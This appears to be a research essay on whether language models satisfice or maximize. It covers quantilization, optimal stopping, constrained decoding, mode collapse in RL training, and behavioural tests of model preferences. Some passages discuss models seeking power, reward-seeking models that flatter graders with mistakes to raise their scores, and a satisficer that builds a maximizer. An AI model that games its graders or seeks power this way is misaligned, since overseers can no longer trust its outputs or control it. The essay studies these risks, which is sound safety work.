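In its announcement, MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing, which it defines as choosing actions that reach some minimal threshold of expected utility. This is misleading because, as the table shows, a quantilizer's cut-off is a rank, so it doesn't move under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order. When all the answers are dangerous, a 0.2-quantilizer still returns one from the least dangerous fifth. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the term quantilization to an agent whose threshold is a parameter set by the designer, which is nearer to Simon's idea. It leaves open whether such an agent could adapt the threshold as it gains experience, as Simon's house seller does.

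Carey studies how to choose $q$. Suppose an answer's true value is its reward minus a hidden loss that averages $k$ over the reference model's answers. A quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average reward minus $k/q$. The table gives this lower bound for the running example.

| $q$ | Possible answers | Average reward | Guarantee, $k = 0.1$ | Guarantee, $k = 0.5$ | Guarantee, $k = 1$ |
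|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference model) | A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | B, C, D | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | C, D | 2.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 | −2.75 |
| 0.05 | D | 3.00 | 1.00 | −7.00 | −17.00 |

Sampling from the top fifth gives the best guarantee when the hidden loss is small, but when the loss is larger, it is better to sample from the top half, which happens to reproduce the satisficer's mixture of B, C and D. At $k = 1$ no fraction guarantees a positive value, so if the system can also do nothing, for a value of zero, a cautious developer would have it do nothing on this prompt. Comparing the guarantee with the value of doing nothing adds an absolute standard that the quantilizer lacks by itself.

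In practice the developer sees the average reward but not $k$. The average reward rises all the way down the table, while the guarantee rises and then falls sharply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem with quantilization. It compares the fraction to a knob that seems to improve performance as it turns, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Small turns may give no warning, because some ways a proxy goes wrong appear only under strong optimization.

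*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. It grants that the approach is appealing because no individual action has to be trusted, just as a random apple from a large heap is very likely fine if only one is rotten. But the reference model in the running example gives A half the time, so if A is the dangerous mistake, a random draw is dangerous half the time. The 0.2-quantilizer can make an action at most five times as likely as the reference model does, which places no limit on a mistake that the model already makes at least one time in five. The quantilizer avoids A only because the reward ranks A low.

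The guarantee also assumes that the reward omits only harms. Carey considers what happens if it can omit benefits too. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large but hidden harms are bounded, there is little need for a quantilizer, and it is better either to take the highest-reward action or to copy the base distribution. If both can be arbitrarily large, copying the base distribution is the only rule with any guarantee. Ordinary behaviour might have large hidden harms and benefits that cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey thought it was unclear whether Taylor's assumption fits any important task, and said experiments were needed to find out.

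Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a conversation has ten messages, a system quantilizes each one at $q = 0.2$, and harm occurs only if all ten take a particular form. Each message can become five times as likely, so the whole sequence can become $5^{10}$ (almost ten million) times as likely. A conversation that the reference model would produce once in ten million tries could happen nearly every time. If harms merely add up from message to message, the bound remains a factor of five. Quantilizing whole conversations would restore that bound in the first case, but the system would have to score them as a whole. Selecting each message by best-of-5 has the same weakness as quantilizing each message.

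### A threshold that comes from maximizing

A rule that stops at a fixed reward level can still be a maximizer. Simon's appendix on the house seller contains an example, and Martin Weitzman's work on search in the late 1970s gives the general case, usually called the Pandora's box problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with a known distribution of rewards and a cost for opening it. The searcher keeps the best reward found and tries to maximize that reward minus the total cost.

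Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply this to language models by treating each draft as a box. All the boxes have the same distribution, because the same model writes every draft. The best policy is to stop at the first draft whose reward $v$ reaches a *reservation value* $\tau$, defined by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v - \tau,\, 0)\big] = c,$$

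where $c$ is the cost of a draft. The left side is the average improvement that one more draft would bring to someone who already has $\tau$. Below $\tau$ another draft is worth its cost, and above $\tau$ it isn't.

In the running example, a cost of 0.3 per draft gives a reservation value of 0.9. The optimal searcher stops at the first B, C or D, just like the satisficer with a threshold of 1. The accepted reward averages 1.5 and the search takes two drafts on average, which cost 0.6, so the net result is 0.9, equal to the reservation value. If the cost falls to 0.1, the reservation value rises to 1.75 and the searcher no longer accepts B. At a cost of 0.02, the reservation value is 2.6 and the searcher accepts only D.

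The shift test shows that this searcher maximizes, which watching it search would not. If every reward falls by 2, the reservation value at a cost of 0.3 also falls by 2, to −1.1, so the searcher still accepts B, C or D, while the satisficer would wait for D. If the searcher may also leave with nothing, at a value of zero, it gives up before the first draft because searching is worth −1.1. The satisficer would incur an average search cost of 6 points to obtain an answer now worth 1, because a pure satisficer, unlike the maximizer, doesn't respond to the cost of searching.

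Weitzman's policy needs the reward distribution, which is unknown for a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm estimates it while generating drafts. After a minimum number of drafts, the algorithm fits a curve to the rewards above the median and computes an optimistic estimate of the reservation value. It stops when the highest reward so far exceeds that estimate. The optimism makes it continue when the estimate is uncertain. For exponentially distributed rewards, Kalayci and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it does than Weitzman's policy.

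Kalayci and colleagues set the benchmark for a good answer to each prompt at the 99th percentile of reward among the model's own answers. A fixed reward level would not work because the typical reward varied widely among 100 prompts, even with the same language model and reward model. An answer at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1, and an answer one reward point below it has a rate of about 0.54, by a formula adapted from Bradley–Terry. They interpret this rate as the approximate probability that a user would accept the answer.

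Their experiments used 200 prompts, four language models of seven to nine billion parameters and two reward models. For each combination, they generated 960 drafts and replayed them in 100 random orders. With the average number of drafts held equal, the adaptive rule beat best-of-n in more than 54 per cent of comparisons for most values of the cost parameter. Another test compared how many drafts each method needed to reach a target acceptance rate. For targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive rule needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer than best-of-n, and the reduction grew with the target.

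Kalayci and colleagues describe the target version in the language of satisficing, recommending it for cases where "good enough" is well defined. With a target of 0.9, the rule accepts any answer within about 0.2 points of the benchmark. But the benchmark is a percentile, so it falls when all the rewards fall. If every answer to a question about drug interactions is dangerous, the rule stops once it has one of the least dangerous, and the formula assigns that answer an acceptance rate near 1. The experiments are good evidence for savings in computation, but they measured quality with the same reward models that guided the stopping, so they don't test whether users would have accepted the answers.

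### Thresholds on some rewards and not others

SITAlign, the method proposed in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, maximizes a primary reward such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while keeping secondary rewards such as harmlessness above fixed thresholds. It chooses each token during generation using estimates of the rewards the finished answer would receive.

For fixed thresholds, the solution has a familiar form:

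$$\pi(z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[\,Q_1(z) + \lambda_2 Q_2(z) + \dots + \lambda_N Q_N(z)\,\big]\Big),$$

where $z$ is the next token, $Q_i(z)$ is the estimated final value of reward $i$ after that token, and each $\lambda_i$ is a weight of at least zero. This is a KL-regularized optimum for a weighted sum of rewards. An ordinary weighted sum has weights that the developer fixes in advance, so it is indifferent to a shift in any of the rewards. Here the weights depend on the thresholds. If harmlessness is comfortably above its threshold, its weight is zero and only helpfulness counts. If every harmlessness score drops, the weight rises and the choice of tokens can change. SITAlign thus passes a shift in helpfulness unchanged, as a maximizer would, and responds to a shift in harmlessness, as a satisficer would.

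The thresholds apply to average scores, however. With a harmlessness threshold of −12, a model that scores −4 half the time and −20 the other half meets the requirement exactly, although half its answers fall below −12. If every continuation scores below −12, no mixture of them can meet the threshold, but the algorithm still picks a next token because it has no option to reject them all.

To justify a threshold on harmlessness, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports a small experiment. Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, answered prompts from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored the answers on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, which suggests there is little to gain from pushing the score much higher. With helpfulness as the primary reward and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat the leading alternative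 by 22.3 percentage points in GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness, counting wins and ties. With a threshold on humour instead, the margin was about 10 points.

The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4, which judged which answers were harmless in the first experiment and which were more helpful in the comparison. The paper suggests using GPT-4's judgements to set the threshold as well. If GPT-4 misses some kind of harm, answers with that harm will pass the threshold and the evaluation won't detect them. The 90 per cent figure also pools answers to many prompts. The same learned reward may mean different things on different prompts, so answers that pass a cut-off of −12 might be mostly harmless overall but mostly harmful on a few difficult prompts.

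### Whether the resemblance buys safety

Taylor hoped that a system that settles for good strategies would be less likely to find extreme ones. MIRI noted that such a system would reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI. Google DeepMind's strategy against misalignment, outlined in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies instead on better oversight during training, with monitoring and computer security in case the training fails.

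A limit that holds a system well below the level at which it works best loses a lot of performance, but a milder limit may lose none. Huang and colleagues found that using a weak reward model to choose among 8,192 drafts gave worse results than taking a single draft, so a developer who stopped much earlier would both gain accuracy and reduce exposure to errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this argument. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward does worse than an agent that ignores the reward, unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some imperfect reward lets it do better than the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a safe and useful amount of optimization exists, but a developer would still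 have to find it with only the imperfect reward as a guide.

A true satisficer is in some ways less safe than the relative methods that resemble it. The definition of satisficing allows any option that passes the threshold, however extreme. MIRI objects that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution gives that action very low probability. The satisficer in the table samples from the reference model and keeps the relative probabilities of the answers that pass, so it avoids this too, but only while ordinary answers also pass.

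A satisficer and a quantilizer may behave differently on hard prompts. The satisficer makes each passing answer $1/p$ times as likely, where $p$ is the probability that a draft passes, and $p can be tiny. With the original rewards that factor is 2, lower than the quantilizer's 5, but after the shift it is 20. Answer E from the discussion of best-of-n is an extreme case, because the reference model gives it one time in a million and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 would reject everything else and return E every time, after about a million drafts. The 0.2-quantilizer would return it five times in a million. A system needs both a fixed threshold, to avoid accepting answers with low scores, and a cap on how far probabilities can move, to protect against wrong scores. One way to combine them is a threshold with a strict limit on the number of drafts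 and the option to decline.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) question whether power-seeking, which they describe as moving towards situations that keep many options open, depends on maximizing. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible ways. A maximizer survives in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5, so it survives for certain in the two cases where death is worth 0, and half the time in the other four.

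Both rules survive two-thirds of the time on average. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result of this kind for maximizers, satisficers, quantilizers, the best of $k$ random draws, and agents that choose outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility. For each rule, if one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, most ways of assigning the utilities favour the larger set, or at least never reverse the preference as often. (Their summary of the Pac-Man example says that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival under every rule, but for the satisficer their own figures show two out of six, with four ties.)

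The result shows that replacing a maximizer with a satisficer or a quantilizer doesn't by itself remove the tendency, but it shows less about how dangerous the replacement would be. An agent that picks an outcome at random also survives two-thirds of the time, and so does one that always picks the worst outcome, on average over the six assignments. The tendency comes from counting outcomes, and it concerns most possible utilities, not the ones developers would choose. Turner and Tadepalli add that the result is less worrying when an agent's goals can be redirected only among immediate actions and not among final outcomes. Picking one of several chat answers is usually closer to the case of immediate actions.

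The theorem for quantilizers also assumes a uniform base distribution, but Taylor's proposal depends on the base distribution being far from uniform. If a reference model chooses a power-seeking plan one time in a thousand, a 0.2-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 200, however highly the reward ranks it, and best-of-5 has the same limit. The KL-regularized optimum has no limit that holds for every reward, so at a small $\beta$ it could choose the plan almost every time. If earlier reinforcement learning has produced a reference model that already chooses such plans one time in five, the 0.2-quantilizer could choose them every time.

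## Whether the trained model itself maximizes

Best-of-n and a quantilizer stay within their limits because code applies the rule to every batch of drafts. Training has no such guarantee, so the resulting model may be far from the distribution that the formula describes. It could give the same answer every time even though the method has a soft optimum, and training toward a pure maximizer may not produce one.

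### From the formula to the weights

Stopping training early doesn't simply produce a milder version of the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, works out the path for a very simple model that has one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty. As training follows the gradient of expected reward, two answers' log-odds change at the rate

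$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward.

In the running example, the average reward starts at 0.75, so $p\,a$ is about 0.19 for C and 0.11 for D. C gains faster, despite its lower reward, because the model gives it three times as often. The ratio of C's probability to D's rises from 3 to about 4.5 before it starts to fall. At its peak, the average reward is about 1.7, close to that of the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$, but the half-trained model gives C 58 per cent of the time and D 13 per cent, while the optimum gives them 32 and 29 per cent. Stopping there would leave a model that favours the second-best answer over the best one more strongly than the reference model did.

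A real model also has no separate number for each answer. All its answers to all prompts depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer changes the probabilities of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, write the effect of training on answer $j$ as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i) \approx \eta\, A_j\, U_i \cdot U_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, and $U_i$ is the direction in weight space that makes answer $i$ more likely. If $U_i$ and $U_j$ point in similar directions, rewarding one answer promotes the other as well. Among correct solutions that a Qwen model wrote to mathematics problems, those using the same method had much more similar directions than those using different methods. The formula for the optimum has no such term.

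Shared weights allow training on one problem to help with another, but the benefit can run out. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The model kept improving on its training problems, while its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition outside the training set, rose and then fell. In both cases the reward was for a correct final answer, so a flawed reward can't explain the gap.

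DAPO omits the penalty, and Dymetman cites another 2025 paper that recommends dropping it on the grounds that it is too cautious for long chains of reasoning. According to Huang, Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 kept a penalty but set $\beta$ at 0.001. At that strength, the penalty for always answering D in the running example would be 0.003 points of reward. Without a penalty, the objective is close to plain expected reward. These methods still limit each update, as PPO does, but they measure the change from the model's latest version, so many small changes can add up.

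Restoring the penalty may not help much. Huang, Wu and colleagues resumed training from the checkpoint with the best AIME score, using it as the new reference model and trying penalties of different strengths. Values of $\beta$ up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence, which penalizes the model heavily for giving answers the reference model rarely gives, but only lightly for dropping answers the reference model often gives. If a model stopped giving A, which makes up half of the reference model's answers, and kept the other three in proportion, its divergence would be only $\log 2$, or 0.69. Adding one correct answer from the best checkpoint to each group of samples worked better.

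### Collapse when several answers score the same

Expected reward does not depend on how probability is split among passing answers, but training can still end up with just one of them. Suppose a checking rule passes C and D and fails A and B. C and D have the same advantage, so under the equation above, the ratio of the more common one to the other grows. By the time the simple model passes 90 per cent of the time, C is about 23 times as likely as D, up from three times at the start. The KL-regularized optimum keeps the ratio at three for any $\beta$.

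Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, even with equal rewards, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every answer passes, all the advantages are zero and there is no drift. Drift between C and D requires some answers to fail, and it slows as failing answers disappear. It also comes from the path that training takes, since every mixture of C and D scores equally under the objective.

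In one test of the effect, two destinations on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO ended up sending nearly every run to the destination with more routes, despite a bonus for randomness. Another experiment measured what share of the correct solutions language models could produce after training on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles with many correct solutions.

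| Puzzle type | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with some data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D shapes consistent with a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules consistent with observations | 10% | 61% |

Inverse-probability scaling, the proposed remedy, divides each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group, which removes the advantage of being common. The GRPO runs on these puzzles included a KL penalty, so the results show that ordinary GRPO loses solutions, but not how much worse training would be without it.

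With the scaling and no KL penalty, training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0, 17, 33 and 50 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward changes them to 22, 24, 26 and 28 per cent. The rule is therefore not purely relative, because it depends on where zero is, but it has no threshold for acceptable answers. Failing the shift test shows that a rule uses some absolute level of reward, which need not be such a threshold.

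Dymetman demonstrates collapse on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the reference model writes a passing sequence 35 per cent of the time. The trained model's choice of the third symbol can depend on the second but not on the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to passing sequences.

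Dymetman trained the model with a KL penalty and weakened the penalty in steps. The pass rate rose to nearly 1, and the entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, while the filtered model's entropy was 2.0. The model wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97 per cent of cases at $\beta = 0.2$, and 000 alone in 97 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$.

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the handicap, since a model that can't match the filtered model can still get a high pass rate by memorizing a few sequences. That explains the collapse to three sequences better than the collapse to one. A model that picks any first symbol and repeats it also passes every time, and it stays closer to the reference model than one that always writes 000. With a small $\beta$, the three-sequence model therefore scores higher on the objective, and the handicap allows it. Gradient ascent probably got stuck before finding it, a possibility Dymetman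 discusses in general terms as an "optimization gap".

Huang, Xu and Li trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five methods: GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the reference model, one of them the KL penalty. Under each method, accuracy itself improved for a while and then collapsed abruptly. They attribute the collapse to training that concentrates on a single strategy, meaning a group of answers that updates strengthen or weaken together, when a varied set of problems needs several. Multiple-choice science questions were an exception, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers.

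To test the explanation, they had another model suggest four ways of solving each training problem and added a term to the objective that kept any one approach from growing much faster than the rest. A small Qwen model trained this way scored 56.7 per cent on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3 per cent for the best of the other methods. The competition has 30 problems and the model tried each four times, so the difference is 16 correct attempts out of 120. The suggested approaches gave little or no benefit without the balancing term, which supports the idea that the loss of strategies caused the collapse in accuracy. A model whose accuracy has collapsed is a poor example of a maximizer whatever the cause, because it earns less reward than it did earlier in training.

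### Does settling on one passing answer count as maximizing?

Under a pass/fail reward, a model that always gives the same passing answer, C, counts as a maximizer, since choosing any of several tied options is maximizing. But the model is equally a satisficer, which may take the same acceptable option every time. Every passing answer is both best and good enough, so narrowing among passing answers cannot show which rule a model follows.

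Grading answers above the pass mark would distinguish a maximizer from a satisficer. If D were clearer than C and the reward took account of clarity, continued training towards a maximizer would shift the model to D, while a satisficer would have no reason to move. Withdrawing the favourite answer is less informative here than in the café, because a customer who can't have curry still knows about the soup, but a collapsed model may have almost stopped producing D. In the HypoSpace results, GRPO's models missed most of the correct solutions, which shows that their range of answers was narrow but not whether they preferred the highest score.

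### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Some people who call a trained model a maximizer mean that it aims at reward, not just that its answers score well. Alex Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking appeared in the previous section, argued against this inference in a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the training equations, reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the weights. When an answer scores well, training strengthens whatever computation produced it, so the model can improve without representing reward at all. For example, a model rewarded for correct sums may have learned only how to do sums.

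In GRPO, for example, the earlier groups with rewards around −2.5 and around 7.5 had identical advantages, so the updates carried no information about how high the rewards were. Turner concluded that developers can't infer a model's goals from its reward function and have to find out what dispositions the training produced.

The strongest reply is Ajeya Cotra's argument in *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022) that a capable model which understands how people score it can often do better in training by aiming at the score than by aiming to be honest or useful. If graders sometimes prefer a flattering mistake to an unwelcome truth, a score-seeking model outscores an honest one on those questions, so training strengthens score-seeking wherever it occurs. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but it still could. His argument also suggests that training can reinforce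 score-seeking only if the model already does some of it, just as it couldn't reinforce abstention in groups where no answer abstained.

Neither outcome would show whether the model has a threshold for good enough results. A model whose goal depends on its score might aim only for a passing score, and a model with no such goal might try to maximize something else, such as the length of its answers.

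*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that no system built by optimization can have a real standard. It says such a system treats constraints that should be absolute as weights to trade against other considerations, and keeps producing text where a genuine agent would stop. The KL-regularized optimum does treat abstention this way, as one more answer with a reward and a probability. But this describes the objective, and Turner's argument is a reason not to assume that a trained model works the same way inside. Training that involves trade-offs could still produce a model that follows a simple rule, such as declining every question of a certain kind, so whether a model does this has to be judged from its behaviour.

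### What models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known behavioural test in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

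They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their own highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the rankings carry over from forced choices to free answers. It is weaker evidence of maximizing, because the question asks for a favourite, and someone who is usually content with "good enough" would name one too. The other answers, up to 40 per cent, could reflect noise in the fitted utilities or a willingness to settle for less, and the test can't separate these.

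Like the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons, the fitted utilities also have no meaningful zero point. If a model did divide outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, this method would not show where the boundary was. Letting the model reject both outcomes, as Rho and Lee let labellers do, could show this.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) question the numbers themselves in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The gap between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function reproduced the answers. Their test concerns a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, so it doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it does show that consistent rankings don't guarantee consistent estimates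 of how much more one option is worth than another.

A maximizer should also work harder for outcomes to which it assigns higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first reproduced the earlier finding: fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then set writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won a competition. The outcome ranked high in that model's own utilities in one version and low in the other. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared the results.

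| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for extra effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

Offering the preferred prize made no reliable difference to quality in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models had room to improve, because a plea for effort raised quality in 25 of the 28. A model that maximized its stated utilities and believed the offer should have written better for the better prize. Perhaps the models didn't believe the offer, but the harmful prizes did affect their work, so they weren't ignoring the offers altogether.

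These results are roughly what a two-valued payoff would produce, where the model divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable and treats all the acceptable ones alike. Quality didn't depend on which ordinary outcome was at stake, but it fell when the outcome was harmful. A simpler explanation is that the drop may be left over from refusal training, since Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. A graded series of causes, from excellent to terrible, would show whether quality falls suddenly at some point or declines steadily.

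Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out whichever task they chose. More capable models were again more consistent, which makes it harder to dismiss the earlier rankings as answers with no bearing on what models would choose to do. Some models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, first or second, but the statistical analysis removed this effect.

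One experiment by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues comes close to testing whether models have a preferred amount of work. Models chose between doing a task some number of times and doing it twice as many times, with pairs ranging from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as writing crossword clues. If a model chose the longer version of small jobs and the shorter version of large ones, its preferred amount would lie in between. The researchers mainly report the average preference for shorter versions, which doesn't show whether such a point exists. Finding one wouldn't rule out maximizing, because a model that maximized enjoyment minus effort would also have a preferred amount.

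Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe a game with the same difficulty, from a 2025 study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck. The model earns points but incurs a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. A model that stops short may have an inner standard that fewer points meet, or it may be maximizing points minus the penalty. Telling these apart requires a game in which extra points carry no penalty. A model with an inner standard would then stop at the same level however many more points it could get.

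A different test is to ask a model to hold a quantity steady. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues put language models in simple simulations lasting many steps, some of which required keeping a value near a target. The models often managed this at first, but in some runs they then began pushing the value up without limit. This looks like maximizing, and it happened even though too much of the quantity was bad under the instructions. But the prompt gave the target, so success would only have shown that a model can follow a stated target. The failures could come from a drive to maximize or from a habit of repeating and enlarging recent actions as the record of them grows. Changing the target partway through a run would help separate these explanations, because a model still tracking a target would reverse direction, while one repeating its recent actions would continue as before.
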